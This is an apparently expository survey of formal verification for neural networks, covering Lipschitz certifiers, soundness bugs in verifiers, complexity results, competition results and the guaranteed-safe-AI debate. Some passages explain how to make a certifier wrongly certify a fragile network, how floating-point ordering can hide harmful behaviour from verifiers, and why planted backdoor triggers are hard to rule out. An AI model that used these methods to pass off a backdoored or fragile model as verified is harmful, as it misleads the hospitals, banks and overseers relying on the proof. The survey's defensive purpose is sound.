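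Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(3x₁) and ReLU(2x₂), so the norm of its hidden layer is 3. If the gap between the two classes is 2·ReLU(3x₁), the last layer contributes a factor of 2, and the Lipschitz bound L is 3 × 2 = 6. The gap is 1.5 at x₁ = 0.25 and zero at x₁ = 0, so a change of 0.25 is enough to make the classes tie. A certifier that calculated the hidden layer's norm as 2 would get L = 4 and wrongly certify the answer at x₁ = 0.25 for changes up to 0.3.

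### Why power iteration gives too low a bound

Leino and colleagues estimated the norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM (the transpose of the matrix M times M) and measures how much M lengthens the result. The operator norm is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector, so the estimate can never exceed it. If the method stops early, the estimate is too low.

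Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix, which is never smaller than the operator norm. It then replaces M with MᵀM, whose norm is the square of the original, repeats the calculation and takes the square root of the result. Each further round adds another square root. For the hidden layer in the example, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1), the first three estimates are:

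| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| Second | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| Third | 2.97 | 3.01 |

The true norm is 3. An estimate of 3.01 may make the certifier reject a robust answer, but an estimate of 2.97 may make it accept one that is not robust. Power iteration can also never approach 3. If it starts from the vector (0, 1), it gives 2 at every step, because this matrix never turns that vector towards the direction it stretches most. A random start is very unlikely to be such a vector, but a proof must cover that case.

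### Three ways to mislead the old certifier

The first flaw was in the rescaling that keeps numbers from overflowing during power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing the vector by it. When a layer's weights were so small that the length was below 10⁻⁹, this made the estimate too low.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which hardly changes the correct bound. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of 10,000 test images correctly and robustly for changes of up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found a change within that limit that altered the network's answer. Someone could use the same method to publish a fragile model that appears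 robust.

The second flaw was that, when comparing the winning class with the others, the program left out every class tied with the winner instead of only the winner itself. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing left to compare and certified the answer as robust to changes of any size. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie.

The third flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated a bound of exactly 0, which certifies everything. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers and regard the third as an inevitable result of the program's floating-point arithmetic.

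### What Dafny checked

In Dafny, a programmer writes down what must be true when a function starts and what it guarantees when it finishes. Dafny accepts the function only if it can prove the guarantee, usually with help from intermediate facts that the programmer supplies. For the new certifier, the guarantee is:

If the certifier accepts the scores s, the distance ε and the bounds L, then for every network N for which L is valid and every input v with N(v) = s, N gives every input within ε of v the same answer as v.

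A second guarantee is that the function that computes the bounds returns valid ones. The certifier rejects an answer when L·ε is greater than or equal to the gap, so it rejects every tie, even for ε = 0. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, a mistake that Dafny would have rejected in the code.

The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds the largest possible error back to the bound. To find the square root of x, it uses an ancient method that repeatedly averages a guess r with x/r. Starting from 2, the guesses for the square root of 2 are 1.5 and then about 1.417, which stay above the true value of about 1.414.

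Checking one answer takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Computing the bounds takes much longer but happens only once per network. Tobler and colleagues ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop, using 10,000 test images for each network.

| Images | Accuracy | Change allowed (ε) | Certified by the old program | Certified by the Dafny program | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
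| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
| Small photographs | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

The safer method certified almost as many answers as the old program. For the digits, attacks changed the answer for about 2.5% of the images, so at most 1.72% were robust images that the certifier rejected. However, the networks were trained to keep the bounds small, and the photograph network was about 30 percentage points less accurate than the best robust networks of other designs. The tests included no medical, financial or security data. Tobler and colleagues mention malware detection as a use, but the certificate would have the same weakness there as other distance-based certificates.

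The certifier's correctness proof takes three textbook facts about vectors and matrices as axioms, and users have to trust Dafny, which relies on an SMT solver rather than a small kernel. The specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum. It also assumes real-number arithmetic, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to a network that runs in floating point.

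### How often verifiers have been wrong

False proofs are hard to count because nobody knows the right answers to difficult questions. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks could not find. A verifier that reports any of the 206 corresponding properties as proved must be wrong.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 of them as proved, and alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported up to 10 each, depending on their settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither could handle the transformer networks, which accounted for 19 of the 2023 version's errors.

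The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that mishandled pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. The library treated every averaging window as moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when a window moved by a different distance. The two programs therefore gave the same false results, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The library's developers have since corrected it. The cause of Marabou's error is unknown, though its developers suspect a fault in how it worked with Gurobi.

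None of the tools produced a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the type used for dosing and network traffic. This is somewhat reassuring for those uses, although the tools left many of the planted questions unanswered.

Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 annual competition. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one incorrect result and 3,164 solved questions. NeuralSAT had 94 against 2,637, nnenum had 58 against 1,378, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955 against 254. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. But they can also miss false proofs when no other tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by an AI from instructions in ordinary language), came second and had no incorrect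 results.

Errors also occur in the other direction. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks that are robust by design. In one construction, the first layers map every input in the region to the same point, so the answer cannot change however large the rest of the network is. Tests with these networks revealed several numerical-tolerance problems and one programming error in popular verifiers.

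### Rounding and ties

Most verifiers model a network as computing with real numbers, but deployed networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used differences between real-number and floating-point arithmetic to hide harmful behaviour in neural networks. In simplified form, one unit computes a sum that is always 1 with real numbers but can be 0 in floating point, depending on the order of addition. Later layers reverse the network's answers if the sum is 0. A verifier that analyses the real-number network finds nothing wrong, but the network gives wrong answers on a machine that adds in the order that produces 0.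 All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to attacks of this type. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be analysing the real-number network.

If nobody has tampered with a model, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when a property barely holds. A user can allow for them by adding a margin, such as asking for a proof that a drug level stays below 19.99 mg/L when the limit is 20. The margin would not protect a hospital or bank that buys a model from someone who built it to exploit rounding. Networks that use integers avoid the dependence on the order of operations, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that they require different verification methods.

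Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with 15 minutes for each. Most attempts were inconclusive, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. For three of the tools, roughly a quarter or more of the definite verdicts were wrong, but all of these errors were safe programs reported as unsafe. Only PeSCo reported unsafe programs as safe.

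Exact equality causes a related problem. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, which is why the dosing specification excluded a dose of exactly zero. The usual workaround treats "less than" and "at most" alike, which is safe if it widens the verifier's search but not if it narrows it. To prove that a drug level never exceeds 20, a verifier should search for levels above 20. If it searches for levels of 20 or more, finding none still proves the rule, but it may return a level of exactly 20 as a false counterexample. To prove that the level always stays below 20, the search has to include 20, or the verifier could report a false property as proved.

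The competition had a similar problem with numerical tolerances. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly. They still accept outputs that miss a condition by up to 0.0001, but no longer use such a counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

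A proof assistant does not catch any of these errors if the verifier's result enters as an axiom, as Marabou's did in the dosing proof.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers usually read a property from a file in the VNN-LIB format and the network from a separate file in a format called ONNX. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four faults in the first version of VNN-LIB:

- It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants.
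- It could describe only one network with one input and one output.
- Users could not state whether they meant real or floating-point numbers.
- It did not define precisely which mathematical question a file asks, so nobody could prove that a verifier answers it correctly.

The second fault affects the fairness and monotonicity checks for credit models, which compare two copies of a network. Users had to merge the copies into a new file, so the file they verified was not the one the lender would run. In the new version, users can write a property that refers to several networks and specify that two of them are the same. A verifier can then reuse its calculations for one copy on the other.

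In the new version, a property specifies the number type of each input and output. A user who wants the verifier to reason about real numbers must write "real", and so accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues defined the grammar and meaning of the language mathematically and checked the definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

The meaning of a network file in the ONNX format is still not settled. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation described convolution, a common operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. Differences in interpretation can produce false proofs, as the pooling error did. VNN-LIB 2.0 works around this by leaving a place for a definition of the network's operations, which can be filled in for each version of ONNX. A group has been working on a precise definition of part of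 ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

Verifiers have started to adopt the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. The tools could read most of these files and used the old format for the rest. The organisers aim to drop the old format in 2027.

### Proof certificates and independent checkers

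Proving a whole verifier correct would be very hard, because verifiers are large and change often. A verifier can instead output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Tobler and colleagues applied a similar principle by verifying a small certifier rather than the training software.

Take again the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2, and the proof by splitting at x = 1 that f(x) is at most 1.5. The certificate records the split and a contradiction for each part:

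- For x ≤ 1, f(x) = x, so a violation needs x > 1.5. Subtracting x ≤ 1 from this gives 0 > 0.5.
- For x ≥ 1, f(x) = 1, so a violation needs 1 > 1.5.

A checker only has to confirm that the parts cover every case and that the recorded combination of inequalities in each part leads to a contradiction. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the parts or the combinations. For larger networks, the certificate lists the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them up.

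Marabou can produce proof certificates for several kinds of network unit. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too. Another checker, written in the proof assistant Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for proved properties as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate would reveal faulty reasoning such as the pooling error only if the checker interpreted the layer correctly. It also would not show how the network behaves in floating-point arithmetic.

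A proof assistant's kernel can contain errors too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so checking a proof with several versions gives stronger evidence that it is correct. This matters most when a proof is too long for a person to read, like the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026, which has about 17 million lines.

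If Rocq checked Marabou's certificate for the dosing network, the result would become a theorem instead of an axiom, and users would no longer have to trust Marabou. Rocq would need the network's weights, which Vehicle leaves out for reasons of scale. The dosing network has about 9,000 weights, so it may be small enough for this. Checking could still be slow, because Rocq would have to check a contradiction for every case Marabou considered.

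## The cost of exact verification and the size of model it reaches

The number of cases to consider limits both verifiers and the programs that check their certificates. Each extra ReLU unit can double that number, so the dosing network, with 192 units, has up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations. Marabou could still settle the questions about this network because a verifier can rule out most combinations in bulk. If the bounds on a unit's weighted sum show that the sum is never negative, or never positive, within the region, the unit has only one possible case. Verifiers call such a unit stable and split only the unstable ones into cases.

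The saving varies from network to network. Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and it gives strong reasons to think that no method can guarantee a large saving for every network.

### Why proofs cost more than counterexamples

If a network breaks a rule, a single input shows it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network. Nobody knows of equally short, easily checked evidence for every network that obeys the rule. Problems whose "no" answers always have such evidence form the class co-NP. Verifying ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which means that it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and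 hardness results in this field usually depend on that belief.

Adrian Wurm gives one such translation in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. It starts from logical satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or not b).

Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two functions, each made from two ReLU units, represent the variable and its opposite:

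T(x) = 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

F(x) = 2·ReLU(½ − x) − 2·ReLU(−x)

T gives 1 for true and 0 for false, and F does the reverse. For each bracketed part of the formula, the network adds the values of the members and caps the sum at 1. The output M is the sum of these capped values.

With a = 1 and b = 0, both brackets give 1 and M is 2. With a = 1 and b = 1, the second bracket gives 0 and M is 1. Wurm proves that an input between 0 and 1 never gives a higher M than the true-or-false values it rounds to. For example, a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The rule "M is always below 2" therefore holds exactly when no values make the formula true. Here the rule fails, because a = 1 and b = 0 make the formula true.

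A formula with 100 variables and 500 brackets has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, but the network that encodes it needs only 1,401 units. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on all such formulas.

### Backdoors, private inputs and uncertain weights

Wurm uses arguments like this to classify properties that matter for security and certification. The table combines those results with earlier ones for ReLU networks.

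| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the answer stay the same near a given input? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the score monotone in a given feature? | co-NP-complete |
| Do applicants who differ only in a protected feature get the same decision? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of a secret input? | co-NP-complete |
| Does a trigger, chosen from a finite list of values, force a particular answer? | One level above co-NP (Σ₂ᴾ-complete) |
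| Can errors in the weights push the output into a forbidden range? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The monotonicity and equal-treatment checks for credit models are thus no harder in principle than a robustness check, and the same solvers can handle them. Wurm calls the third property counterfactual fairness, but under that definition only the protected input changes, so it is the flip test, not the causal notion of Kusner and colleagues.

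The fourth property, non-interference, would apply if a hospital wanted a model to ignore a confidential test result. Wurm considers the exact version too strict for trained models, because a network will depend at least slightly on any input that correlates with something else in the data. A more practical rule would limit how much such an input can change the output.

A backdoor is a weakness planted through the training data. For example, someone who supplies training samples to a malware detector could make it classify as harmless any file with certain values in ten particular bytes. A verifier can check whether one given trigger works on every file, but ten bytes have about 10²⁴ possible values. Wurm proves that no method can always find a backdoor, or rule one out, with a manageable number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different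 are the same.

Some scanning tools search over continuous trigger values instead. In the logic network above, an input of exactly ½ makes both T and F equal to 0, so the variable and its opposite both count as false. No real trigger made of zeros and ones can do this, so the search may report a backdoor in a clean network. Wurm suggests this may be why such tools sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

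The last row of the table covers networks whose weights in use differ from the verified ones because of rounding, faulty memory or imprecise analogue chips. Normally a verifier multiplies unknown inputs by known weights, which keeps the constraints linear. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of unknowns. The problem then belongs to ∃ℝ, the class of questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. Wurm shows that this happens even in networks with no ReLU units, which are easy to verify when the weights are known, and that reducing the uncertainty does not help.

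Approximate methods can still prove useful results. *NNV3* reports a test on a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers. The weights in one layer could vary by 0.2% of their range, roughly the error from rounding them to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images and could not settle the other 31. An earlier method proved this for only 13 images.

Verification is harder still in the worst case when it models the computer's rounding exactly, even though finite precision leaves only finitely many inputs to consider. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete when the network uses fixed-point or floating-point numbers and the specification refers to their bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and it contains all the classes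 in the table.

### What hardness does not imply

These results apply to the hardest network of each size, which may be very different from a trained one. Tools can verify even some networks designed to be hard. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all of them within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per question.

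The aircraft networks from the Reluplex work show how much methods have improved. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Some practical questions can be settled with hardly any division into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without dividing the problem. It settled 149 of the 150 questions about classifiers that sort malware images into families. On CIFAR-100 photographs, it found 33 counterexamples but proved no properties, while the best tool proved 127.

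The cost also depends on how a network computes its function. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to every weight does not remove the worst-case hardness of verifying a network, so the hardness does not depend on very precise weights. The proof does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, since they are not logic puzzles with noise added. A bank or hospital therefore generally cannot know how long a check will take before trying it.

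### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets. Its winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main part, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions came from a single set about networks with only 128 hidden units, and without that set the share settled falls to 91%.

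The table gives the winner's results on five sets.

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Malware images | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image networks, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, a large image network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

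The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but in some of its verification problems only one pixel can change, which leaves most units stable.

The 2026 competition does not support the occasional claim that Marabou verified a network of 68 million nodes. Marabou did not take part, and the 68 million in Ladner and colleagues is the number of weights in the largest of a set of networks that generate and then check pictures of a vehicle on the road. These networks take only five numbers as input, which makes the input region much easier to search. The claim may come from confusing weights with nodes. Weights are far more numerous, since 1,000 units feeding another 1,000 have a million weights between them. In the dosing and traffic cases, Marabou checked networks with 192 and 384 hidden units.

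### Rules about pairs of inputs

Monotonicity, equal treatment and global robustness all compare two runs of a network. Bounding each run separately ignores how the two inputs are related. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has outputs between 0 and 1 for x from 0 to 2, so separate bounds show only that two outputs differ by at most 1. If the inputs are at most 0.1 apart, the outputs of each ReLU also differ by at most 0.1, because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The outputs of f therefore differ by at most 0.2, while the true maximum is 0.1.

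*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by splitting on these differences. Suppose the sums entering a unit in the two runs differ by anything from −1 to 1. The outputs differ in the same direction as the sums, and by no more than the sums do. A single pair of linear bounds has to cover both positive and negative differences, so it allows the outputs to differ by up to ½ even when the sums are equal. Bounding positive and negative differences separately removes this error.

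On 817 problems, including aircraft networks and classifiers of digits and traffic signs, this method solved more in less time than splitting the units of each run. It is still incomplete because the sign of a difference does not determine whether the unit is active in either run. Some error therefore remains, and the tool may raise a false alarm.

Confidence-based global robustness requires that no small change to an input alters the answer, but only where the network's confidence is high enough. Without this condition, almost every useful classifier would fail, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has boundaries between its answers, and a tiny change can cross one.

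Local robustness tools can handle networks with thousands of units, but *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier method for the confidence-based global property reached only 15 ReLU units. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, handles networks up to 500 units wide, networks with six layers of 50 units, and up to 561 inputs. One test network recognises human activities from wearable sensors, a technology increasingly used in healthcare.

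TwoSafe represents sets of values as zonotopes, shapes given by a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move. It uses one zonotope for each of the two runs and a third for the difference between them. The team checked the method's core results in the proof assistant Isabelle, but a programming error in the tool could still produce a false proof.

Athavale and colleagues also introduce a weaker rule. The original forbids any small change to the input that turns a confident answer into a different one, while the new rule forbids this only if the second answer is also confident. With a threshold of 90%, the new rule would allow a small change to move a malware detector from 98% confidence that a file is malicious to 55% confidence that it is harmless. This is acceptable if analysts review every uncertain file, but otherwise an attacker could exploit it.

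The 2026 competition had a set of 50 monotonicity questions about aircraft networks. Four tools settled all of them, each time by finding a counterexample. Finding a counterexample is easier than proving monotonicity, so these results give little evidence of how large a network can be proved monotonic. Another set, on networks for databases and video streaming, included some monotonicity questions, and the winner proved all 194 properties in it.

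### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, rely on attention, a step in which each part of the input draws information from the others. The network scores how relevant the parts are to one another, uses exponentials to turn the scores into proportions, and uses these as weights in a sum. Unlike the weights of a ReLU network, these depend on the input, so the sum multiplies unknowns by unknowns. The products and exponentials remain nonlinear even after a verifier has chosen a case for every ReLU unit, so it has to approximate them.

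Text can also be of any length. Bollig's lecture notes cover a related difficulty with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one sequence. Fixing a maximum length avoids the problem, but the proof then does not apply to longer texts.

Often there is also no specification to verify against. A maximum dose can be stated mathematically, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a good reply to a patient's question.

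The transformers in the competition classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy. They have two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers. The winner proved robustness for 123 of 200 pictures when every pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. That could be a real advance, but the set contains few or no known counterexamples, so a tool that accepted false properties would not be caught. The organisers marked ten of ACT's results on other sets as incorrect.

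Another approach verifies a small classifier that takes the output of a language model as its input. In the competition's language benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The benchmark has two such networks, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that handles medical questions. For each sentence, the specification defines a box around the numbers for a set of reworded versions and requires the network to give the same answer at every point in the box. Tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662, although the networks had been trained for robustness.

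These results concern only the classifier. Many points in each box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A rewording that nobody generated may also lie outside the box.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the logic used in the sepsis case to generated text. The bounds are essential because the number of possible texts grows so fast with length. A model choosing among three words at each step could produce about 3.5 billion different 20-word texts from a single prompt.

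The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights, so for now checking an agent's actions is much more practical than verifying the language model behind it.

### Smaller networks, training for verifiability and statistical guarantees

The simplest way to reduce the computation that exact verification needs is to use a small network. Small networks suit credit applications and patient measurements, which often consist of a few dozen numbers, much better than they suit images and text.

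Training can also make a network easier to verify by rewarding it for having tight bounds, but this usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for several image networks trained in this way, each on 10,000 pictures with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. These are two of them, for changes of up to two brightness steps:

| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
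| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The standard and wider networks can't be ranked by robustness until a verifier settles the remaining pictures. The standard network looks more robust, but if all the unsettled pictures turned out to be robust, the wider network would have the higher share, 74.6% against 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing in total. For changes of up to eight steps, the networks classified only about 57% of the pictures correctly.

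Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue for statistical guarantees instead. They consider a perfect model unlikely for any real task and propose estimating the probability that a model fails on a randomly chosen case from actual use. The computing time per case depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many combinations of states its units can take. If 3,000 independent random cases produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million cases without a failure.

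Such an estimate needs a reliable judgement of each answer, and it applies only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Bensalem and colleagues also want to analyse the whole system around the model, because some risks arise only when the parts interact.

*NNV3* includes a sampling mode for networks too large for its exact methods, such as those that outline regions in lung X-rays. SobolBox, a tool in the competition, also relies on sampling, and its developer describes its reports that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition, 204 of these reports counted as correct, so a score can include statistical results as well as proofs. The organisers marked two of SobolBox's results as incorrect.

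A low failure rate among typical patients is useful evidence about a dosing network, although the network may still fail often for a rare group of patients. A low failure rate on typical files is much weaker evidence about a malware detector, because an attacker can search for the rare file that the detector misses.

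## What a proof leaves open: the specification, the model of the world and the regulator's question

Faster verifiers would let people prove statements about larger networks, but someone would still have to choose the statements and supply the equations for the patient, the market or the attacker. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the assurance a proof can give.

### System, environment and property

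*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as deciding whether a model S of a system satisfies a property Φ in a model E of the system's environment. In the antibiotic case, S is the dosing network, E is the drug equation and Φ is the limit on the concentration.

Seshia and colleagues argue that all three are harder to write when the system learns. Engineers who check a chip can let the environment model E include more behaviour than will occur, because a chip that works in all those cases also works in the real ones. This approach fails for a driverless car. If the model lets other drivers do anything, no car is safe in it, and the verifier reports collisions that would never happen. A realistic model has to describe how people drive, and the engineers may not be able to list the variables that matter.

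One remedy Seshia and colleagues propose is to specify the whole system instead of its learned part. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, but the requirement that a self-driving car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state. The proof then needs an assumption about how reliably the network detects objects, so part of the difficulty remains. They accept an approximate specification for the network.

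They also want systems to check their assumptions while they run. Suppose the illustrative vancomycin patient has 10 mg/L in the blood and takes 646 mg. The drug equation predicts 7.3 mg/L twelve hours later. If the drug spreads through 35 litres instead of the assumed 50, a blood test will show about 9.2 mg/L, and software that compares the two figures can stop the next dose. This limits the damage from the wrong assumption but cannot prevent it, because by then the first dose has taken the patient to 22.2 mg/L, above the limit of 20.

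### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Seshia, turned this three-part picture into a research programme. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world outside it. A rule against overdoses needs such a model because an overdose happens in a patient, whereas a rule that loan applicants be treated equally concerns only the network's inputs and outputs.

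They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Scale | A limited version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | Level 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
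| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Level 4: automated search for failing inputs | Level 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. If Marabou's result is correct, the overdose proof has a verifier at level 9, but its specification is at level 3.

They argue that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants and should meet standards at least as strict. Testing cannot show that a system meets such standards, because testers miss failures that determined users find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after a test, for instance if people start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars. They conclude that developers need a guarantee based on an explicit model of the world.

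The conclusion follows only if someone can build a good enough model, and that is where critics attack. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A proof is about symbols, so it holds for a real system only as far as the model matches that system.
2. Nobody has a model of a human body, a crowd or an economy that is accurate enough for this purpose.
3. Even perfect laws of nature would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.
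4. Someone also has to confirm that the machine in use is the one in the proof.
5. For physical systems, the result is therefore an estimate and not a guarantee.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* focuses on the second step, saying that a proposal that depends on predicting effects on human biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". On the third step, Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

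They answer the rest of the criticism by including the uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 for each 12-hourly dose, the guaranteed probability of safety is 95% for 24 days of treatment and 48% for a year. These are lower limits, and the true probabilities may be much higher. But ε has to come from data rather than from a proof, so they accept the critics' conclusion that the end result is an estimate. The two sides still disagree about how much better an estimate becomes when its assumptions are written down.

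A further reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. That may be true, but the AI's ability to predict would not give people a model they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility in models of human behaviour. They suggest letting each simulated person do anything within a stated set and requiring safety in every case. If the set is too wide, this produces the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues describe.

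The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step, which is stronger for some subjects than for others. The equation for a car in a crosswind is simple, and engineers can measure how well it fits. A one-compartment equation already fits vancomycin poorly. One of the programme's own examples, an agent for medical diagnosis, uses a model of the human body as its world model. Its specification is that the agent should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. The programme describes its examples as ranging from nearly practical to unrealised, but neither this specification nor this world model is close to a form that a verifier could use.

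The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme built on these ideas, which Dalrymple first directed. In April 2025, nine teams were to develop guarantees for AI in sectors such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA has since cancelled the planned second round of physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The agency's reason is that AI advanced faster than it had projected, which disproved its assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. The programme will now produce less evidence that proofs about physical systems work, though the change is not evidence that they fail. Software is also easier to prove things about, because a programming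 language defines what each instruction does, while nobody has a comparable definition of how a patient's body behaves.

### Whether anyone can specify the task

Bollig remarks that a person who could define a dog picture would probably not need a network, and the point applies generally. A complete specification gives the right answer for every input, so someone who had one could turn it into an ordinary program. People turn to machine learning when they cannot write down a procedure, so the tasks where learning is useful lack complete specifications.

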